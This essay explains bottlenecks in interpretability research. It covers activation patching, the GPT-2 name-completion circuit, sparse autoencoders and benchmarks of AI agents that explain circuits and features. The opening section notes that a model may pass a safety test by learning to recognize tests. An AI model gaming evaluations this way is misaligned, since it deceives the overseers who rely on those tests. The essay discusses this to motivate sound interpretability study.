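# Compute and human judgment as bottlenecks in interpretability research

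## What does interpretability research consist of, and what can hold it up?

Interpretability research is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how that computation produces its behavior. A neural network is a program that runs on millions or billions of numbers, called parameters. A training procedure automatically adjusts these numbers until the network does well on a large body of examples. Engineers design this procedure but don't specify what the network learns from it, so the companies that build large language models (networks that predict and write text) can measure what their models do without knowing how they do it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a practical reason to find out how: a model may pass a safety test because it has learned to recognize tests, and its outputs alone often do not reveal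 this.

Researchers at first worked largely by hand, looking at one neuron at a time. Models have since grown too large for that, and researchers now pass parts of the work to software, including agents. Agents are language models that plan, call tools and run code over many steps with little supervision. How much this helps depends on what was slowing the work before. Barez and colleagues write that looking inside a network takes researcher time as well as compute (the processor time that experiments use), and that experiments are complex and iteration is slow. These burdens vary across the tasks in an investigation.

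### The parts of a network and the tools for studying them

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them through a stack of layers, then gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, for how well it would fit next. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that part of the network produces along the way. Researchers study activations to learn how the network processes a particular sentence, because activations vary with the input while parameters stay fixed after training.

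Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head assigns a weight to every token up to that point and copies information mainly from the tokens with the largest weights. Researchers say the head "attends" to these tokens. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

A single neuron usually responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond, at least roughly, to a recognizable concept or pattern. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers that make up an activation. The more of that mixture an activation contains, the more strongly the feature is present.

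A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If h is the activation, z the list of feature strengths and D(z) the reconstruction, training in the standard version minimizes

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, the other term penalizes using much of the dictionary at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is a set of unlabeled directions. A person or a model still has to examine the texts that activate a feature to determine what it represents.

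A circuit is the subset of a network's components that together carry out a particular task. Correlations cannot show that a component belongs to a circuit, so researchers intervene on the network. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the activations while the network generates text and observe how the output changes. For example, they can compute a direction for refusal by taking the difference between the average activations on requests that a model refuses and on requests that it answers. Moving activations along this direction changes how readily the model refuses. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering shows influence without explaining the mechanism, because the intervention may disturb several features at once.

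Activation patching measures a component's causal effect by replacing its activation with the value from another input. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such techniques for non-experts, uses two landmarks as an example. A model continues "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher then runs the Colosseum sentence again, but overwrites one activation with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. If nothing changes, the information is elsewhere. Real experiments use most of their compute repeating this test over many layers, positions and sentence pairs.

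### One investigation in four steps

An interpretability project consists mainly of proposing a hypothesis, designing inputs that test it, running the experiments and reading the results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes a process of forming hypotheses, running targeted experiments and refining conclusions, in which human expertise becomes a bottleneck. In a classic example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small finds the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 sentences of this type, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average lead was 3.56 logits, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the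 wrong one.

A simple procedure that would produce this behavior is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. The team's central hypothesis was that a few attention heads do the last part by attending to the remaining name and copying it to the output. They formed this hypothesis only after a first round of experiments had singled out those heads. In practice the four steps form a loop, and a project can start at more than one of them.

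Testing the hypothesis requires stimuli, which are inputs built for the test. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. For each sentence, they made an altered version with three unrelated names in the name slots. This version keeps the grammar but repeats no name, so it no longer has a single plausible answer. A different alteration would have tested something else. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this for a similar sentence, in which the names appear in the order John, Mary, John and the answer is Mary.

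| Names in the altered sentence | What has changed | What patching then traces |
|---|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | The answer is John, who comes first | The identity and the position of the answer |
| Mary, John, Mary | The answer is John, still in second place | The identity of the answer, but not its position |
| John, Mary, Alice | No name occurs twice | Whatever depends on a repeated name |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | Every name is new and none occurs twice | All the components involved |

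A computer can easily fill in templates. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), which returns to the same task, uses twelve templates, 149 first names, 16 places and 16 objects, enough for tens of millions of sentences. Deciding how the two sentences in a pair should differ takes judgment. In that paper, they differ only in the repeated name. If the researcher makes a mistake in this decision, the code still runs without an error message, but the results measure something other than what the researcher intended.

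Wang and colleagues used path patching, a refined form of patching that alters only the direct route from one head to a chosen destination. They ran the original sentence, replaced what one head sends directly to the output with what the same head had sent for the twin, and recorded how much the correct name's lead changed. Among all the heads, three stood out because replacing their contribution cut the lead sharply. Replacing the contribution of two others increased the lead, which means that these heads normally reduce it. The team then worked backward through the network to find the heads that influence the first three, and then the heads that influence those.

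To work out what each head does, the team needed tests tailored to each guess. The three heads placed an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The team also computed what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called these three the Name Mover Heads. Four other heads turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name, using information from earlier heads that detect the repetition. The finished account has 26 heads in seven groups, including a surprising group of backup heads. When the team disabled all the Name Movers at once, the correct name's lead fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over the copying.

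### Measuring the effect of a patch

Raw logits are hard to compare across sentences, so researchers usually put the effect of a patch on a common scale. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, do this for the case in which one copies an activation from the run on the intact ("clean") sentence into the run on the altered ("corrupted") one:

patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

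Each term is the correct name's lead over the wrong one. In an invented example, the lead is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run, where the wrong name is ahead, and 1 in the patched run. The effect is (1 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 2/4 = 0.5, so patching this one activation restores half of the behavior. A value of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a value of 1 means it fully restored the behavior.

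Wang and colleagues patched in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behavior, whereas copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the behavior needs that component. If either of two heads can do a job alone, breaking one changes nothing, and a researcher who runs only this test will conclude that neither matters, even though restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the behavior back.

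Choices like this affect what a researcher finds. Zhang and Nanda tried to recover the name-completion circuit by patching every head in the network, one at a time, and flagging those whose effect lay at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the effect by the correct name's lead, they detected only one of the three Name Movers, the heads that write the answer. They concluded that the original discovery had required both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

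### Choosing the question and checking the finding

Two further tasks come before and after these four steps. The first is deciding what to study. Wang and colleagues picked name completion because it is linguistically meaningful and a person can state an algorithm that solves it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a later study of the same model and task, adds practical reasons: the answer is a single token, which makes it easy to score, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. These reasons all make the task convenient to study, but neither they nor the four steps that follow can settle whether the result matters for anything larger.

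Interpretability researchers put most weight on causal validation, which means testing an explanation by changing the network's internals instead of only observing correlations. Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in three ways. They switched off everything outside it and found that it kept 87% of the full model's lead for the correct name. They confirmed that each head in the circuit contributes at least a little. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, because performance should fall equally in both if the circuit contains everything the model uses. The two performed similarly when the team removed randomly chosen heads or whole groups. But when the team searched for the most damaging combinations, they found sets of heads whose removal created a gap between the circuit and the full model of up to 3.09 logits, or 87% of the original lead. The circuit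 therefore reproduces most of the behavior but doesn't fully explain how the model produces it.

The team also used the circuit to predict that, if the model finds the answer by detecting repetition, a second mention of Mary should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. With an extra mention of John instead, as a control, the share was 0.4%. This is good evidence that repetition matters, although the team concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit. The circuit is now so well known that, as Haklay and colleagues found, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 can recite it without running an experiment.

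### Three inputs that can run short

A bottleneck is the input whose increase, with the others held fixed, would raise research output most. If a laboratory could double either its compute or its experts' hours, the bottleneck would be the one whose doubling led to more findings. Nobody has a good unit for research output, so this comparison usually remains a thought experiment, but it helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that the largest item in the budget must be the one that limits the result.

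By this test, different parts of the name-completion study had different bottlenecks. A full check of completeness would require removing every possible combination of heads from the circuit. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each additional head doubles the number. Wang and colleagues judged an exhaustive search intractable and sampled instead. More compute would have let them sample more, but doubling it extends an exhaustive search by only one head, so a better search method would have helped far more than a second machine. They also skipped several checks on two groups of heads, citing lack of time. Another researcher could have done those checks, and for one of the groups an earlier paper had already laid out the analysis they had in mind.

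The team still could not explain most of the damaging combinations, which mixed heads from several groups, or why the heads that turn the Name Movers away from the repeated name attend where they do. More processor time would have produced more data of the same kind, and more programmers would have produced it faster, but the team lacked an idea about what to look for.

Researchers supply both routine labor and research judgment, so "people" is too coarse a category. Routine labor is skilled work whose correct outcome is easy to recognize, such as coding a specified experiment. Research judgment, which many sources call "taste", is the ability to decide what is worth studying, what counts as evidence and when to stop. Errors in judgment tend to take longer to notice. A bug in a patching script often shows within minutes, but researchers may spend months on a badly chosen question before anyone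 realizes the mistake. Most tasks require both kinds of work. Producing a thousand sentence pairs, for example, takes judgment to decide what should differ between the sentences of a pair and routine labor to write them.

Barez and colleagues propose dividing the work roughly along this line. Software would extract candidate features and circuits, rank them, draft explanations and run standard checks. People would define the scope, adjust the priorities, investigate failures and decide what the findings imply. This is a recommendation for responsible practice, and it leaves open how much of the human work agents could already do.

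Contrasting compute with people made sense when the same people supplied both routine labor and judgment. Agents separate the two by using compute to do the routine labor. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built to explain the parts of known circuits averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds of experiments per component. A researcher would otherwise have had to set up each call, but now the laboratory pays for the calls as part of running a language model. The same project therefore uses compute to run both the network under study and the agents that study it.

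Forecasters of AI progress already make this distinction. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), two earlier forecasting models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and GATE from the research institute Epoch, count compute for experiments separately from compute for automation. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from the AI evaluation organization METR, lists full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, a form of judgment, as separate drivers of the AI Futures Model.

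A shortage of one input also matters less if another can replace it. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. For AI research in general, the evidence is split. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate that compute and labor are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements when they account for the scale of state-of-the-art models. Neither estimate is specific to interpretability, where many experiments run on models as small as GPT-2.

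A laboratory that doubles its compute now has to decide how to split it between larger experiments and more agents. More agents can ease a shortage of routine labor, but they ease a shortage of judgment only to the extent that they can supply judgment themselves, which may vary by task.

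## Can AI agents propose good hypotheses about a network?

Hypotheses about a network can be bounded or open. A bounded hypothesis answers a question such as "What does this attention head do?", after someone has chosen the behavior and located the part of the network to explain. An open hypothesis answers a question such as "What mechanism explains this surprising behavior?", where the cause may lie in the prompt's wording, the training data or any component of the network. The study of name completion in GPT-2 small began with an open question, which became bounded once patching had singled out three heads. Most tests of agents use bounded questions because their answers are easier to score.

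### Describing a function from the outside

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an early benchmark for such agents, contains more than 2,000 small functions that imitate parts of trained networks. Some compute numeric formulas, some rearrange strings of letters, some look up facts such as a country's capital, and some return a high value for words connected with a hidden concept. The team made many of them harder by adding noise, combining two functions or changing the rule for some inputs. For example, one function gives a country's capital unless the country is in Asia. An agent had to describe what a function computes by running it on inputs of its choice, without seeing the code.

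In one case the hidden concept was road transport. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 first tried six unrelated words, and only "car" scored high, at 0.98 out of 1. Over three more rounds, "bus" and "motorcycle" also scored above 0.95, while "airplane", "boat" and "helicopter" scored almost 0. The agent correctly concluded that the function responds to ground transportation.

Even this agent, the best tested, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. One reason was that the agents searched narrowly, tending to start with simple words such as "apple" or "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to spiders or to *The New York Times*. When Schwettmann and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten words, two of them related to the concept, its success on concept functions rose from 56% to 89%. Letting it then run its own experiments did not raise this figure further, but such experiments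 did raise its success from 74% to 92% on functions that look up facts.

The agents also missed local detail, such as a small range of inputs that follows a different rule. In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, an article from the team's own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, Tamar Rott Shaham says the agents probably took too few samples in the irregular regions. But an agent could also sample a region and still describe it wrongly. One numeric function stays at about 9.7, drops steeply when x is between roughly 4 and 8, and then stays at 0.7. The agent tested every whole number from −50 to 50, which covered the drop, but reported that the function falls between −6 and 0.

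### Explaining the parts of a known circuit

FIND's functions only imitate parts of a network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) moved the test to circuits inside transformers, the type of network that underlies today's language models. Nobody knows the true role of most components in an ordinary transformer, so the paper used transformers that existing software had compiled from short programs for tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Further training then made each network's parameters look like those of an ordinary transformer without changing what each component does.

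The resulting benchmark, *AgenticInterpBench*, has 84 circuits with 163 components. Of the components, 43 are attention heads and 120 are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), the parts of a layer that process each position in the text separately. The team left out the name-completion task because agents may remember its published solution.

Their agent, HYVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), receives the location of a circuit and five examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. It examines one component at a time. It first writes and runs code to record the component's activations or attention, then proposes a hypothesis in plain language. To test the hypothesis, it designs and runs an intervention, such as activation patching. If the result contradicts the hypothesis or is ambiguous, HYVE proposes a new one, up to three per component. After examining all the components,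 it gives each one a role label and a short description, and infers what task the circuit performs.

One of the circuits computes a running fraction: at each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. For the input c, x, a, the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3. The circuit has two components, an MLP in the first layer and an attention head in the second. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, running HYVE, explained the MLP as follows:

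1. **Observation.** It recorded the MLP's output for the tokens x, a, b and c. The output for x lay at a distance of about 2.65 from the others, which were only 0.04 to 0.07 apart from each other.
2. **Hypothesis.** It proposed that the MLP detects whether the current token is x and passes on a yes-or-no signal.
3. **Validation.** It replaced the MLP's output for an x with its output for a c, and then did the reverse. The patching effects were 0.97 and 0.99, so the patches switched the model's behavior almost completely.

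The patching showed that the rest of the network uses the signal, which the observation alone did not establish. The description also matched the MLP's true role.

The attention head is harder to explain. It attends equally to all positions so far and averages the MLP's signals, so signals of 0, 1 and 0 give the required 1/3. One version of HYVE correctly reported that the head computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends mainly to the x positions, which would overstate the fraction. One plan for testing the head was to replace its output with an average value and measure how much performance drops. This test can show that the circuit needs the head, but not whether the head attends equally to all positions or favors x.

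Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four language models. The first two score columns below come from human ratings of 17 components, and the other three come from the full benchmark.

| Model | Hypothesis follows from the observations (0–2) | Plan tests the hypothesis (0–2) | Code calls that run without error | Quality of component descriptions (0–1) | Tasks identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% | 0.46 | 63% |
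| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% | 0.59 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% | 0.58 | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% | 0.25 | 25% |

The three proprietary models nearly always proposed hypotheses that followed from their observations, and each added an unsupported detail only once. They had more trouble testing the hypotheses. GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but almost half of its code calls failed. Claude's code nearly always ran but often tested only part of the hypothesis. Khan and colleagues conclude that generating hypotheses may not be the main bottleneck.

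The score of 1.94 comes from a single author's ratings, though, and a hypothesis can follow from the observations and still be wrong. When two language models compared the final descriptions with the true roles, the proprietary models received only 0.46 to 0.59 of the available credit. The two people who rated the test plans often disagreed, so the gap between 1.41 and 1.24 means little.

The role labels are an even weaker measure. The five labels include "mapper" for a component that transforms each input separately and "aggregator" for one that summarizes several positions. The models chose the right label for 67% to 79% of components. But the benchmark's counts imply that labeling every MLP a mapper and every attention head an aggregator would be right 64% of the time, without examining any network.

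### How much testing adds to the first guess

Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE without its validation stage, so the first hypothesis went directly into the final description. The share of tasks identified fell by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. The quality score for component descriptions fell by at most 0.07. Most of the final score therefore came from the first guess. They treat this version only as a diagnostic, because even a correct description does not count as a mechanistic explanation until an intervention supports it.

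Agents do not always run such interventions unless required to. The team gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the same underlying model and information as HYVE but without its fixed stages. Claude Code identified as many tasks as HYVE did, about 77%, but made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observations alone, and in the other 4 it inferred the task from the input-output examples without loading the network. Those 4 cases show that an agent can name a circuit's task correctly without learning anything about the circuit.

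Testing hypotheses helps with both features and circuits. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that proposes several competing hypotheses about a feature and tests them on prompts written for that purpose. Its explanations were better than one-shot explanations, which a model writes from the evidence it is given without running experiments.

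### A circuit in an ordinary language model

Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE on Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters, to see whether the results hold for an ordinarily trained network. They chose ten components linked to adding three numbers and used their own interventions to determine what each one does. They deliberately included four that appear to carry the answer but make almost no difference when removed. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions.

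Claude described 8 of the 10 components correctly and the other 2 partly. GPT-5.4 got 6 right, 3 partly right and 1 wrong. Gemini got 1 right and 7 wrong, often because it mistook a component whose output pointed toward the answer for a cause of the answer.

In one of Claude's successes, the loop let it correct a wrong first hypothesis. Claude first proposed that a certain head is one of the main heads that carry the third number to the end of the prompt, where the model produces the sum. If so, disabling the head should have caused errors, but accuracy did not change. Claude then proposed that the head is a backup that matters only when two other heads are disabled. Disabling all three reduced accuracy more than disabling only the other two, which supported the revised hypothesis.

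The benchmark may overstate the agents' ability because its circuits have only two components on average and perform tasks that a person can write as a few lines of code. Gemini scored best on descriptions and tasks for these small circuits, but was far behind on Llama-3-8B. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that success on small algorithmic circuits is a poor guide to success on larger ones. In both settings, people had already located the circuit, so the agents never had to search the whole network for it.

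### From one component to an unexplained behavior

Open questions often start with a puzzling output. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Google's Gemma-3-27B gave a wrong answer about code that defines a function randomNum(max, min). Its answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, but the function actually returns values from 2 to 11. An agent traced the mistake to the parameter names, which suggest a range. The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the names "max" and "min", and in 1 of 30 after the agent changed them to "a" and "b".

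Karvonen and colleagues argue that models can already propose plausible causes for most such behaviors. They took four cases from an earlier paper, co-written by three of them, that had used an interpretability tool to find each cause. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired prompts translated into English with answers still in the original language. The team described each behavior, without its cause, to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for five hypotheses, repeating this ten times per model. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Both models had finished training before the cases were published, so they could not have memorized the answers.

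From this the team expects that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to find a roughly correct explanation. If so, recognizing the right hypothesis is a scarcer skill than proposing it. But four cases are little evidence for such a broad expectation, and the team says that none of the causes is very surprising in retrospect. The explanations its agent produces, like the one about parameter names, also concern behavior. They identify what in the prompt matters but don't describe what the network computes from it.

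A larger test of open hypotheses covers science in general rather than neural networks. In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) introduced MechHypoBench, a benchmark with 300 tasks based on 244 papers and 150 datasets from 14 fields. For each task, the team turned a mechanism from a paper into equations. They then used the variables of a real dataset from another source as the experimental conditions, and used the equations to generate outcomes with some noise. They also replaced telltale scientific terms so that agents could not just recall the paper.

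An agent sees part of the data and writes a hypothesis in words. A separate language model then reads only this hypothesis and predicts whether the outcome rises, falls or stays the same between two hidden conditions that differ in one respect. The score is the percentage of correct predictions, so a vague hypothesis gets a low score even if it sounds right. In hard tasks, the effect of one variable depends on the others, so a simple analysis that considers each variable separately gets most of these comparisons wrong.

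| What the scoring model reads | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The true mechanism, described in words | 87.6% | 82.9% |
| Hypothesis from the best agent (Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol) | 64.9% | 50.8% |
| Hypothesis from Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
| A text that belongs to a different task | 38.1% | 39.9% |
| Nothing | 16.7% | 16.8% |

On hard tasks, even the best agent scored 32 points below the true mechanism, and Claude Code scored lower than an unrelated text. These scores are low partly because agents failed to deliver a valid answer within the rules on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks, depending on the setup. Xie and colleagues scored each failure as if the agent had written nothing.

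Part of the gap came from evidence the agents overlooked. On 40 tasks, the team gave two of the agents summaries of how the outcome varied across conditions. The summaries contained no new data, yet they raised both agents' scores by 10 points. Instructing the agents to keep careful records of their findings added only about 2 points, since an agent can't record a pattern it never noticed. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in FIND, where a few well-chosen examples helped it more than its own search. Even with the summaries, the agents still scored below the true mechanism, so they also had trouble combining the evidence into an explanation.

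The Claude models' success at guessing causes doesn't necessarily conflict with these results, because the two tests have different requirements. Karvonen and colleagues allowed several guesses, used familiar kinds of cause, and accepted a hypothesis if it named the right cause. In MechHypoBench, the agent submits one hypothesis about an unfamiliar system and has to specify when each effect occurs. Interpretability researchers usually need hypotheses of the kind MechHypoBench requires. An agent studying a network has an advantage, though, because it can test new inputs at will, while the agents in MechHypoBench could only analyze the data they were given.

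*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on open hypotheses about networks. Its agent system starts from a request as broad as making language models safer through interpretability, and draws on a database of 13,000 studies of how AI models work. A language model judge rated the system's hypotheses as more novel, important and testable than those of Claude Code and another research agent. These ratings measure how promising the hypotheses look, not whether they are true.

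In one case study, Mechanist also tested its hypothesis. Suppose a prompt states that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is actually in New Jersey. Some models then give Los Angeles as the real location, or New Jersey as James's belief. Mechanist proposed that separate computations for beliefs and facts interfere with each other. In Pythia-1B, a small research model, disabling one attention head cut accuracy on questions about a person's belief from 86% to 34%, but accuracy on the facts only from 78% to 71%. Disabling three other heads cut accuracy on the facts to 21% and raised accuracy on beliefs to 100%. This is good support for separate computations, and shows that an agent can arrive at an open hypothesis worth testing. But Mechanist's developers chose to publish this success, so it doesn't show how often the system fails.

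Bounded hypotheses are now cheap to generate, at least for small circuits that someone has already located. HYVE's entire loop cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit in fees for the proprietary models, so a laboratory can afford several candidate explanations for every component it wants to understand. It is also easy to list plausible causes for open questions. A hypothesis precise enough to predict new cases still takes much more work, because someone has to find the relevant evidence and devise inputs for which the rival explanations predict different results.

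## Can agents design the inputs that test a hypothesis?

An input can test a hypothesis only if a rival explanation predicts a different result. For example, if a feature responds to a sentence about a sleeping cat, that doesn't show that it represents the animal, because a feature that detects the letters c-a-t would also respond. The hard part of designing inputs is thinking of the other explanations and finding inputs that distinguish between them.

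### Positive cases, near misses and controls

A good set of stimuli contains positive cases, which express the suspected concept, near misses, which resemble it but don't express it, and neutral controls, which are unrelated to it. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5 that had to find the feature for "cat" inside a language model. The agent compared three candidate features that all responded to a sentence about a cat. The table gives their activations, with a dash where the paper lists no value.

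| Test text | Feature A (the letters "cat") | Feature B (part of the concept) | Feature C (the animal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| My cat sleeps on the windowsill | 32.9 | 19.9 | 31.0 |
| Copycat killer | 44.0 | – | 1.3 |
| Catalytic converter | 24.5 | – | 0.0 |
| Whiskers twitch, pouncing on a laser dot | – | 43.8 | 27.2 |
| Soft purr, tortoiseshell markings | – | 5.5 | 45.9 |

Feature A looked best on the first sentence alone, but the two near misses ruled it out because it fired on both, while feature C stayed close to zero. Only further positive cases could reveal the fault in feature B, which responded strongly to whiskers and pouncing but hardly at all to purring and coat patterns.

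The texts that expose a mistaken hypothesis depend on how it is wrong. If it is too broad, testing texts that it predicts will activate the feature can be enough. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes test texts for SAE features. Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogs such features, described one as detecting English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

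If a hypothesis is too narrow, testing only examples that fit it will keep confirming it. The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated this in 1960 with a game in which people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and proposed other triples to discover the rule behind them. Many settled on "increasing even numbers", although any increasing sequence fitted the rule. They could discover the mistake by proposing 1, 2, 3, but not by proposing 8, 10, 12, which fits both rules. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that people who more often tested triples that contradicted their own hypothesis found the rule sooner and more often. Language models showed a similar weakness in the rule-discovery games of *FalsifyBench* (2026), where models that mostly proposed examples fitting their current hypothesis were less likely to find the rule.

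### Editing images to test a neuron

Agents were already designing inputs for vision models in 2024. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4V and investigated single neurons. MAIA could retrieve the 15 images from a standard collection that most activate a neuron, generate new images from a written description, and edit existing ones.

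MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models* describes a neuron that responded most strongly to images of people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. It was unclear from the photographs whether the neuron was responding to facial expressions, chins or neckties. MAIA therefore made images that varied one thing at a time, and found that adding a bow tie to a face increased the activation. Editing can also create combinations that no photograph contains, such as a horse with antelope horns.

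To test MAIA's descriptions, Rott Shaham and colleagues had a fresh copy of GPT-4 use each one to write prompts for seven images that should activate the neuron and seven that should not. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than those of MILAN, an earlier method that describes the top images without experimenting, and often about as well as those of human experts who used the same tools. The team also built 85 artificial neurons whose targets they knew. For these, human judges preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to the experts' in 53%.

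MAIA's image tools limited its results because they sometimes failed to follow instructions. The team therefore told MAIA to ask for a bow tie to be replaced with a plain shirt rather than removed. A better image generator improved the results without any change to the agent.

Better tools could not fix MAIA's confirmation bias, though. It sometimes wrongly confirmed its first hypothesis or drew a conclusion from very few images. As a partial remedy, MAIA could pass its images to another copy of GPT-4V, which described them without knowing the hypothesis. People had to catch the remaining mistakes.

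The method was also fairly expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a cheaper model, at a cost of about $65 for 100 neurons in one vision model and $116 for 100 in another. These costs include second attempts on neurons that got no description the first time, about 10 in the first model and 20 in the second.

### Keeping rival hypotheses alive

An agent that holds only one hypothesis has little reason to write inputs that could refute it. InterpAgent, which Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built, avoids this by testing competing hypotheses about each feature. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched prompts that should not. It then measures the activations, ranks the hypotheses on seven criteria, and revises them based on their weakest results, for up to four rounds.

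One feature of a Gemma 2 model had the one-shot explanation "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". When the agent tested this explanation, the prompts that should have activated the feature did so no more than the controls. After revision, the leading hypotheses all described the feature as responding to informal French, mostly in discussions of technology. For the best hypothesis, the two groups of prompts differed by about 2.5 standard deviations.

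Two of the revised hypotheses in the same case had almost the same wording, but the gap was 1.4 standard deviations in the expected direction for one and 0.7 in the wrong direction for the other. The prompts probably caused this difference, so a nearly correct explanation can fail because the agent tested it with poor prompts.

A revised hypothesis ranked first for 64% of the features tested when the system ran on GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that refinement consistently beats one-shot explanation. But each one-shot explanation competed against four revisions, so if all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The Gemini and Claude results are close to that figure, and GPT-4o mini's one-shot explanations ranked first more often than chance would predict.

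Han and colleagues provide better evidence that testing helps, because they compared one final explanation from each method. They studied four layers in each of three language models, with only ten features per layer. In all 12 comparisons, texts based on their agent's explanations activated the intended features more reliably than texts based on Neuronpedia-style one-shot explanations. The gains were smaller when the task was to predict activations on existing texts.

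InterpAgent can also search for features or neurons, given groups of prompts to compare. In one test, it looked for four neurons that help a small transformer close quotation marks in Python code, which researchers had already found in about a day of manual work. It found two of them in under two minutes. One of the two it missed fires on both single and double quotes. That neuron did not stand out because the team had put the two kinds of quote in separate prompt groups.

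### Finding one feature among 131,072

*SAEScientist-Bench*, published in September 2026, tests stimulus design on a larger scale. In each of its 20 tasks, the agent is given a concept and has to find the feature that best represents it in an SAE with 131,072 features. The tasks cover 17 concepts, including Turkish, job postings and weather forecasts. Three concepts appear in two tasks each because the benchmark uses two layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google.

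An agent can submit up to 64 texts at a time. The tool returns either the features that respond most strongly or the activations of features the agent has chosen to compare. The agent decides when to stop and submits one feature. Tan and colleagues ran ten agent configurations, each a language model in a coding environment, three times on every task.

They then compared each chosen feature with an expert reference feature. For this they used eight positive texts, eight near misses and four neutral controls, none of which the agents had seen. The first of three scores measures how prominent the feature is on the positive texts. If r is a feature's average position when all the features are sorted by activation, then

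Rank = 100 × 2r(expert) / (r(chosen) + r(expert))

A score of 100 means the two features are equally prominent. In the Portuguese task, the reference averaged position 13, while the feature that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose averaged about 643. The score is therefore 100 × 26/656, or about 4.

The second score measures selectivity. It uses the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text activates the feature more than a randomly chosen near miss or control, with a tie counting as half:

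Selectivity = 100 × max(0, 2 × AUROC − 1)

A feature that does no better than a coin flip gets 0, and one that separates the texts perfectly gets 100.

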